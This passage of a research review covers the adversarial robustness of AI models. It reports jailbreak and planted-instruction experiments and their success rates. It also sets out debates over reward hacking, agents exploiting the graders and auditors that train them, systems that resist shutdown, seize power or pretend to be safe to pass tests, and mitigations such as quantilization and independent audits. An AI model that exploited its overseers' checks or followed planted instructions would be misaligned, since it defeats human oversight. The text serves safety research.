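If the axes count arithmetic operations, some of that shift can arise simply because each training round and search step takes more arithmetic in a larger network. Suppose a network is ten times as large but takes exactly as many training rounds to protect and as many search steps to fool. Training compute and attack compute both rise tenfold. At a slope of 0.5, the new line is then about 3.2 times as high as the old one at any given amount of training compute, even though the larger network takes no more steps to fool. Howe and colleagues also plot both quantities as a share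 of pretraining compute, which removes this effect for Pythia. Part of the advantage is real, because the larger models did need fewer rounds of training.

The comparison is also between compute that the developer spends once and compute that the attacker spends on every input. This could favour the developer, who might protect a model against millions of separate attacks with one training run. But an attacker who finds a string that works on many inputs also spends that compute only once. Reinforcement learning against a reward model is closer to this case, because the policy can reuse any exploit it finds.

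Finally, the lines describe particular methods of attack and training. A better attack search would lower all of them, and more efficient adversarial training would give the developer more robustness for the same resources. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on an earlier stage of the same project, Gleave (2024) said that defence still took orders of magnitude more resources than attack, and that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit. The extrapolation could be right, but results from models of up to 12 billion parameters support it only weakly.

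### Three older families

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three model families on five classification tasks. The attack used each model's own gradients to replace words with supposed synonyms. The table gives the attack success rate for the smallest and largest model tested in each family.

| Task | T5, 60M | T5, 11B | OPT, 125M | OPT, 13B | Llama, 7B | Llama, 13B |
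|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84.9% | 66.0% | 23.0% | 15.0% | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| Sentiment of short texts | 73.0% | 76.7% | 15.9% | 18.5% | 15.3% | 15.7% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 95.9% | 92.0% | 21.8% | 11.6% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| News topics | 58.1% | 15.3% | 25.9% | 18.1% | 21.6% | 17.7% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 59.5% | 11.1% | 27.9% | 20.2% | 23.3% | 26.6% |

(Two of the T5 figures are doubtful. The paper also gives 47.5% for the largest T5 on film reviews, and its accuracy figures for news topics imply about 8%, not 15.3%.)

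Larger models usually resisted attack better, and on the two topic tasks size helped T5 a great deal. But the improvement was not steady. The 770-million-parameter T5 was the easiest of its family to fool on short sentiment texts, where 94.0% of attacks succeeded, and the hardest to fool on sentence meaning, where 77.7% did. The two Llama models hardly differed on most tasks.

Model family often mattered more than size. On film reviews, the smallest OPT model was far more robust than a T5 model almost 90 times as large. Yang and colleagues credit OPT's decoder-only design, which most current chatbots share, but the gradient-based attack might also work better on T5.

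In some of these successful attacks, the model's changed answer may be correct. In one of the paper's examples for the sentence-meaning task, the attack changed "culvert" to "septic" in one of the two sentences, and a careful reader might well decide that they no longer mean the same thing.

Yang and colleagues also compared T5 with Flan-T5, a version with extensive instruction tuning. On film reviews, Flan-T5 was easier to fool at four of the five sizes. Studdiford and colleagues had found instruction tuning to be the strongest predictor of human-like similarity judgments. The studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that making a model's concepts look more human may not make them harder to attack.

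Size had just as uneven an effect on robustness in the reward models that Tamber and colleagues attacked and in the Qwen2.5 judges. Image classifiers given adversarial training became more robust as they grew, more steadily but slowly.

### More time to reason

Language models, like the image models above, can use extra computation when they answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the developer can let it write more of them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing more steps protects two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against attack. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

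In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in the prompt. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The attacker succeeded more often with more effort, but at a fixed level of effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the researchers planted instructions in web pages that the model had to read.

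Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Longer reasoning did not help everywhere:

- On requests for help with misuse, an automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. It often found a wording that made a reply no longer clearly against the rules.
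- On altered photographs, the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%, as *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports from the same experiments.
- Some attacks made the model reason less, which left it more vulnerable. This worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
- Unusually long reasoning could be a bad sign. At four of the five levels, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The model sometimes seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops.

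*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in 12 open models. When the limit on reasoning was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that one 32-billion-parameter model ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. But longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests. An 8-billion-parameter model refused about 70% of them at every limit. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to settle.

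They also found that longer reasoning increases risk if an attacker can read it. The risk grows with each token, as the chance of a bad pick did with each draw in best-of-*n*. If each token independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing something the attacker wants, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. In their tests, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer. This was measured strictly, on the reasoning alone, so a model could fail even if its final answer was safe.

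The arithmetic tests show that reasoning can be a powerful defence when the correct behaviour is clear and the model can check its answer against an explicit rule. They don't show that a concept like helpfulness is robust, because nobody has written down a rule for it. Policies trained with Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were usually worse, which suggests the same limit.

The benefit also depends on a model's earlier training, as *Get RICH or Die Scaling* illustrates with a test of image-and-text models. An instruction to ignore text in the picture made the most robust model much harder to attack but did not help the least robust one, which the attack still defeated. Differences in model size did not explain the results.

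### Nonsense and persuasion

After his talk, Gleave suggested that scale may make models more resistant to some attacks and less resistant to others. He thought a meaningless string should not fool a model with the right internal representation, and that enough adversarial training could remove the vulnerability to such strings if developers had the compute for it. But he thought attacks that resemble social engineering, such as getting a model to adopt a persona, might become more effective with scale, because more capable models pick up more of the spurious correlations in their data.

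The idea is plausible. A string of nonsense exploits a sensitivity that people don't have, whereas persuasion exploits the ability to follow context, which developers want the model to have. For example, an attacker can talk a model into playing the wrong role only if the model is able to play roles.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) partly tested whether larger models resist attack better in *Risk Under Pressure*. They attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model with harmful requests, allowing up to ten steps per attack.

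| Kind of attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless string, found with the model's gradients | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| Request reworded repeatedly by another model | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Request placed in a stock framing, such as role-play | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Larger models were clearly better at resisting nonsense attacks, but only slightly better at resisting the other two. This supports the first half of Gleave's suggestion but not the second, because neither of the more persuasion-like attacks became more successful as models grew. However, the smallest model already failed 99% of the time, so those attacks had almost no room to become more successful.

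Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured the compute an attacker needed to succeed on half the requests. With the meaningless strings, the attacker needed 20 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model as for the 0.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so most of that increase is probably because each step takes more compute. The search also ran for only ten steps, and a longer one might have narrowed the gap.

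*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found a related pattern in search engines built on language models. Larger models coped better with surface changes to the text, but size helped less, and less consistently, with reordering and paraphrase. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports results more favourable to scale. Across 21 models that learned a task from examples in the prompt, those with greater capacity tended to tolerate more corrupted examples, provided they could do the task at all, though in one comparison a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 7-billion-parameter one.

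Developers' work on safeguards seems to matter more than general ability in how well the most capable chatbots resist attack. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who heads an attack team at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. Over six months, some models went from failing within 10 minutes to resisting for 7 hours. Davies credits investment in training and in separate classifiers that detect harmful exchanges. In 2026, the institute's team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's then newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

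### What refusal measures

Many of these results measure how often a model refuses harmful requests under attack, which is an imperfect test of whether it has a robust concept of harm. Answering such a request is clearly a failure of the concept only if the model did not recognize the harm. The model may instead have recognized the harm and answered anyway, because something in the prompt outweighed its training to refuse. Or the reply may fall within its developer's rules, even if the researchers' grader counts it as harmful.

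Zaremba and colleagues compare the rules to a body of law and the model to a judge who applies it. A judge can apply a vague law carefully and still reach a result that the lawmakers dislike. The experiments mostly use clear rules, to study how well the model applies rules separately from how well the rules are written.

Refusal can also change greatly while the underlying pretrained network stays the same. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, at four stages of its training.

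| Stage | Meaningless string | Repeated rewording | Stock framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After training on preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The first stage of fine-tuning made the model much more robust, but the next two stages undid much of the gain. The later training probably changed how readily the model complied, since it is unlikely that the model learned what harm is in the first stage and then forgot it.

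Safety training can make a model more resistant to one kind of attack and less resistant to another. In a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, the success rate of rewording attacks fell from 98% to 75%, but that of attacks using meaningless strings rose from 36% to 67%. Whether the model's concept of harm became more robust therefore depends on the attack used to test it.

A high refusal rate can also mislead, because a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero even if it couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In addition, another language model usually decides whether a reply counts as harmful, and such judges have their own weaknesses.

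Howe and colleagues' harmlessness task comes closer to testing the concept, because the model has to pick the better of two conversations and can't succeed by refusing. But none of their classifiers reached 75% accuracy, even without an attack.

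## Does safe AI need concepts that survive maximization?

A learned concept can fail badly under attack and still be good enough for its intended use. A reward model faces strong optimization pressure, because the policy it trains keeps finding and repeating whatever it overrates. A concept used only to rule out bad actions may face much less pressure. Researchers disagree about whether safe AI can avoid using learned concepts as targets to maximize, and about how safe it would be to use them only to rule out actions.

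### Models that help to train other models

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, by Adam Gleave and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that most proposals for building safe AI need robust concepts. In these proposals, a main system acts in the world, and helper models, such as reward models, train or check it. If the main system exploits a helper's mistakes, the helper's approval is no longer evidence that the main system is safe.

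Gleave and his colleagues worry less about mistakes in the main system than about an exploited helper. A main system with good goals might still be able to repair a weakness that sometimes lets outsiders trick it, whereas an exploited helper can give the main system bad goals.

They rate each proposal by how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit its helper. They describe the ratings as subjective.

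| Proposal | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI models help people judge work that is hard to check | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation followed by amplification | High | Low | Medium |
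| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In the first two rows, exploiting the helper is part of what training rewards, and FAR.AI says this is why reward hacking is so common. Scalable oversight should make people harder to trick, but it doesn't protect against an output that fools both the people and the models assisting them.

Imitation gives the main system little incentive to look for mistakes, because training rewards it only for matching what people did. Amplification is meant to exceed human ability by having the imitating model split a hard question into parts and pass them to copies of itself. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that its copies would get wrong. But it also has good information about its own weaknesses, and one corrupted answer could spread through the rest of the calculation.

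Auditing tools only inspect the finished system, but this doesn't fully protect them from optimization pressure, because developers can select for models that pass an audit without training against it. Developers are unlikely to throw away an expensive model over one failed test, and will probably change the training and try again. Suppose an audit wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time, and none of the changes fixes the real problem. If the results are independent, the chance that a dangerous model passes within 20 attempts is 64%.

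The main system doesn't have to be sophisticated to exploit a helper. FAR.AI reports that in the Go experiments, an adversary that started with random weights was winning decisively after training for 0.3% as long as KataGo had. Against a hardened version of KataGo, it needed 6%.

### Will robustness arrive in time?

FAR.AI counts adversarial robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This bar is deliberately low: a system could meet it even if an attacker could trick it into giving away 10% more in every trade, or even divert most of its resources for a while, as long as the damage wasn't permanent and the attacker eventually ran out of ways to exploit it.

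A reward model can meet this standard and still be easy to game. In one of FAR.AI's examples, a self-driving car gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −10 for crashing, but also gets 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. A car that maximizes this reward will circle the block and never arrive. It still has an incentive not to crash, because the mistake in the reward model doesn't reward crashing.

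In 2023, Gleave and his colleagues estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did), a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. This implies an 80% chance that the first transformative systems will be exploitable, along with any helper systems that developers use to train them. These odds are personal judgments made before most of the language-model experiments described above.

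Robustness might be solved early because many failures look like incompetence. KataGo, for example, struggles with positions that require careful counting, and a more capable system might not. It might also be solved later, when research is automated and more money goes into the problem because far more of the economy depends on robust AI. FAR.AI compares this to cryptography, where attackers succeeded for decades and then largely stopped succeeding. Researchers had broken the 1975 Data Encryption Standard by 1999, but its 2001 successor still appears secure.

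The case for "never" is that better AI helps attackers as well as defenders. Human-level intelligence isn't enough for robustness either, since people have lost their savings or their lives to cults.

### Agents that don't aim for a high grade

In 2022, Turner drew a different lesson from the weakness of learned graders. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the agent. He concluded that developers should stop trying to build agents whose goal is to get a high grade.

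He illustrates the problem with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about her evaluation of his work or about working hard itself. While he is young, the results look the same. As he gets cleverer, the boy who cares about her evaluation might notice that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously prefers plans that involve spending time near the teacher. Eventually he might find something to say that would make her approve of anything. The boy who cares about working hard has no use for these discoveries, because they don't help him work hard.

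Turner thinks the complexity of human values doesn't cause the problem. A capable enough agent that wanted a high grade for planting flowers or moving a strawberry would also look for plans that fooled the grader. If even the simplest goals are just as hard to protect, the problem probably comes from asking an agent to maximize a grade at all.

Turner also argues that values can be imperfect in a way that a maximized grader can't. One student may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, but both will probably do well at school. He thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who likes sweets still likes them if one of these influences disappears. A grader, by contrast, must not overrate any plan the agent can think of.

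Agents that act on values still make mistakes. Someone in a bad mood may pick the wrong one of three research projects. But the winner's curse is mild here, because they chose among three ordinary options rather than searching for the one that would most mislead them. Turner expects an agent that can reflect on its own thinking to avoid dangerous lines of thought for the same reason. An agent that values diamonds can predict that imagining a brilliant manipulator won't produce any diamonds.

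He objects to agents that pursue grades after training, but accepts that developers can use grades during training. He suggests producing an agent that values diamonds by fine-tuning a pretrained model, rewarding it whenever it collects a diamond.

### Are imperfect values any safer?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a capable AI system's plans are strongly selected whatever its design. A system that maximizes a grade may choose plans that exploit the grader, while one that acts on values may choose plans that serve unintended values. Shah thought that Turner, who had described the first danger in detail, had compared a grade-maximizing system with an agent that already had the right values.

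Shah asked why the mother wouldn't end up with a son who valued challenging work instead, and who signed up for harder and harder courses while his grades fell. Similarly, a developer who wants an agent to value diamonds might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for producing it. Or the agent might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, which also fits the training examples, and later fill the universe with quartz.

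Turner answered that values don't have to be exact, and that the argument from small errors to disaster applies to graders, not values. He argued that nothing searches for inputs that maximally activate the agent's values, because the values direct the search. Shah agreed that losing one of the influences that make up a value needn't do much harm, but he worried that the agent could acquire a wrong influence, which would then direct the search. He added that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit the grader's remaining errors.

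One of Turner's defenders argued that an agent motivated to get high grades has an extra way to fail. Both designs require developers to give the agent the intended motivation, but this one also requires a grader that the agent can't exploit. Shah agreed that there were two problems but thought that both arise because people can't accurately evaluate what the model does. Inaccurate evaluation leads them to reward the wrong things in training and so instil the wrong values, and if they could evaluate the model accurately, they would already have a robust grader. He acknowledged that this argument was loose, since a partial solution to evaluation might be enough to instil the right values but not to withstand an agent that wants high grades.

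The experiments with reward models support Shah on one important point. The small model that learned to submit empty responses didn't need to aim for high grades, because the training algorithm reinforced whatever the judge accepted. An agent can acquire bad values in the same way before it has any good ones to protect. Still, Turner's approach requires less of the grader. The grader has to judge the behaviour that appears in training correctly, including behaviour selected for high scores, but not every plan that a much more capable agent might later invent.

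Shah also gave an example in which a value comes under pressure after training. An AI system that values diamonds finds a cheaper way to make them that leaves some impurities. It has so many factories that even a 0.001% saving is worth having, so it has to decide how impure a diamond can be. Its search for efficiency leads it to the edge of its concept of a diamond, even though it isn't trying to fool itself. Turner's defender thought such a system would be careful, perhaps by committing to a purity threshold in advance.

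That care would protect the system's own concept of a diamond, which may not be the developer's. Another commenter pointed out that what the programmer considers an exploit may be, by the AI system's concept, a clever new way to make diamonds. Turner's argument gives a good reason to expect an agent not to deceive itself, but it doesn't show that the agent learned the intended concept.

Turner's defender and Shah disagreed less by the end. They agreed that either design would be much safer if developers could see why a model made its decisions, because developers could then stop rewarding good behaviour that happened for bad reasons. The defender still thought instilling values was more promising, though not obviously so. Shah leaned towards graders when people don't yet know what they want, because a grader can give higher scores to plans that help them work it out.

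### Concepts that rule actions out

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks for less than Turner does. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, he responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training. They think a superintelligent system with such drives would prefer a future that people would find worthless, and would have the power to bring it about.

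Carlsmith agrees that the motivations of AI systems built with current methods may well be alien, and that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would destroy nearly everything people value. (He points out that the usual argument for the second claim also applies to small differences between people's values, so either it proves too much or we should worry about powerful people too.) But he denies that developers have to build AI systems with long-term goals that would be safe to optimize without limit. He thinks they could instead aim for systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power, even when they have the opportunity.

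To refuse an action, a system only needs to recognize it as one to refuse. Carlsmith compares identifying cats in unfamiliar photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible. He expects the first task to need a less exact concept of a cat, because nothing is optimizing the photographs to score highly. The dispute over generated faces depended on a similar difference, between sampling a face and maximizing a face score. Likewise, an honest person rules out dishonest options and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing to do.

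He imagines one AI system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour throughout training. If honesty keeps the first system safe, schmonesty may also keep the second one safe, provided the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations the system encounters. People's concepts of honesty also differ in far-fetched cases, but this doesn't usually make them untrustworthy in ordinary ones.

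Carlsmith doubts that a system would cause a catastrophe even if it chose its actions by maximizing schmonesty. The most honest action and the most schmonest action might be quite different, but neither is likely to involve taking over the world. Long-term goals are more dangerous because power helps achieve nearly all of them. He says there are arguments that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future, but he has not seen a comparable argument that a system with slightly wrong rules for choosing actions would probably seize power.

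### Searching for a way around the rule

Developers will also want AI systems that pursue ambitious results, such as earning a lot of money over several years. A rule against dishonesty or power-seeking makes those results harder to achieve. Carlsmith thinks the main danger is that the system finds another harmful plan the rule doesn't cover, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour.

In the simplest case, the system chooses a plan *x* by solving

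$$\max_x\ u(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x)\ge t$$

where *u* is expected profit, *h* is a learned honesty score and *t* is the lowest acceptable score. The search doesn't try to raise *h* above *t*, so in one sense nothing is maximizing the concept of honesty. But if dishonesty pays, the search favours dishonest plans that the honesty score wrongly accepts.

Suppose that one plan in ten is dishonest, that *h* wrongly accepts one in every thousand dishonest plans, and that every dishonest plan earns more than every honest one. A system that considers 10 plans has about a 0.1% chance of choosing a dishonest one. With 10,000 plans, the chance is about 63%. The arithmetic is the same as in the best-of-*n* example, even though the system uses the learned concept only as a filter.

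Carlsmith concedes that small errors in a concept are dangerous when developers rely on it to restrain some other optimization. He is more hopeful about a broad concept such as following instructions. If a system pursues profit only because its instructions tell it to, a flaw in how it understands instructions might also weaken its pursuit of profit, which would make it less useful but not more dangerous. This is plausible for some flaws, but a system that perfectly understood the instruction to earn money and misunderstood the instruction to stay honest would still be dangerous.

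A rule must also have the right weight. If the system gives honesty too little weight, a large enough reward will outweigh it. If the rule is absolute, the system may refuse useful work because of a tiny chance of breaking it. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a mistake, so developers would have to choose a weight between these extremes. He also wants developers to restrict what the system can do, because a system with few ways to seize power has fewer ways around the rule.

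### Which inputs will an AI system meet?

Carlsmith argues mainly that a safe AI system needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every possible input. Image classifiers fail on adversarial examples but are still reliable enough for many practical uses. He thinks chatbots have also generalized fairly well beyond their training. If future systems follow instructions about as reliably as current ones, he expects people could get a lot of useful safety research from them, and that most copies of a system could help if a few went rogue.

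Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent system would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it would have so many more options. They compare this with evolution, which gave people desires that led to children in the ancestral environment but not necessarily after the invention of condoms. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book relies less on the older idea that a goal might leave out one component of human value. He now worries that parts of the goal fit the training data fairly well but have their maximum somewhere quite different.

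Carlsmith regards this as possible but not inevitable. Developers could make a system more capable only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it any dangerous options. The move from safe to dangerous situations would then be smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares assume. But a system pretending to be safe could pass the tests, and Carlsmith says he is very worried about this.

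Turner's comparison with image classifiers is also limited because an agent produces many of its own inputs. A classifier in ordinary use gets photographs that people took for their own reasons, whereas an agent generates possible plans and judges them, and a more capable agent can generate more plans. The inputs it "in fact meets" could therefore include its own search results, which are more likely than ordinary photographs to expose errors. Turner would answer that a reflective agent has no reason to generate misleading plans. That is reasonable for plans that would frustrate the agent's own aims, but not for a profitable plan that gets around a rule.

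Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems that are smarter than people and have alien motivations. He hopes that less capable systems can help researchers find a better way to build AI before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### Ways to limit the pressure

If learned concepts remain fragile, developers can still reduce the optimization pressure on them. Most ways of doing so lower performance somewhat or require more work.

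Imitation applies the least optimization pressure. A system that only copies human behaviour might fit its examples too closely, but FAR.AI considers this a fairly harmless failure. However, the system's ability stops at about the human level, apart from modest gains such as fewer careless mistakes.

A developer can then add a limited amount of optimization. RLHF usually does this with a KL penalty, although that can fail if extreme errors in the reward are common enough. Quantilization sets a stricter limit. The system ranks the actions that a base model would produce and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q*, sampling in proportion to how likely the base model was to choose each one. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

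$$P_{\text{quantilizer}}(x)\le\frac{P_{\text{base}}(x)}{q}$$

With *q* at 1%, a catastrophic action that the base model takes once in a million decisions happens at most once in 10,000, however badly the scorer overrates it. FAR.AI describes a similar method, best-of-*N* with a model that imitates people. Best-of-100 also makes the action at most a hundred times more likely.

The limit also applies to good ideas. If the base model would produce a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, this quantilizer produces it at most once in 10 million. The base model itself must also be safe. The protection weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each step separately, because a sequence of ten steps could become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but requires the system to generate many complete plans for every decision.

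FAR.AI suggests training a model to reproduce best-of-*N* results so that generating them takes less compute. But repeating the process would remove much of the protection. If a developer trained a model to match best-of-100 perfectly and then applied best-of-100 to the new model, a rare response could become up to 10,000 times as common as in the original model.

Updating the grader during training also slows overoptimization, but only if people notice each exploit soon enough and aren't fooled by it. FAR.AI reports that in language-model experiments, reward models still gave high scores to gibberish after repeated updates, so the researchers also needed a KL penalty.

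FAR.AI also proposes periodically returning the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the updated grader. The grader then doesn't need to get everything right the first time, as long as the same exploit doesn't keep working. If the retrained system behaves very differently from the old one, that may reveal an unnoticed exploit. The developer has to pay for the repeated training, and the retrained system may find a different exploit.

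Finally, developers can keep some helpers out of training and use several different kinds. Suppose three audits each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time, but if they all miss the same systems, the figure stays at 10%. FAR.AI warns that exploits often work on more than one model and recommends combining very different methods, such as testing a system's behaviour and inspecting its internals. The audits stay independent of training only if developers don't use the results to adjust the system until it passes, even though those results may be their best information about what went wrong.
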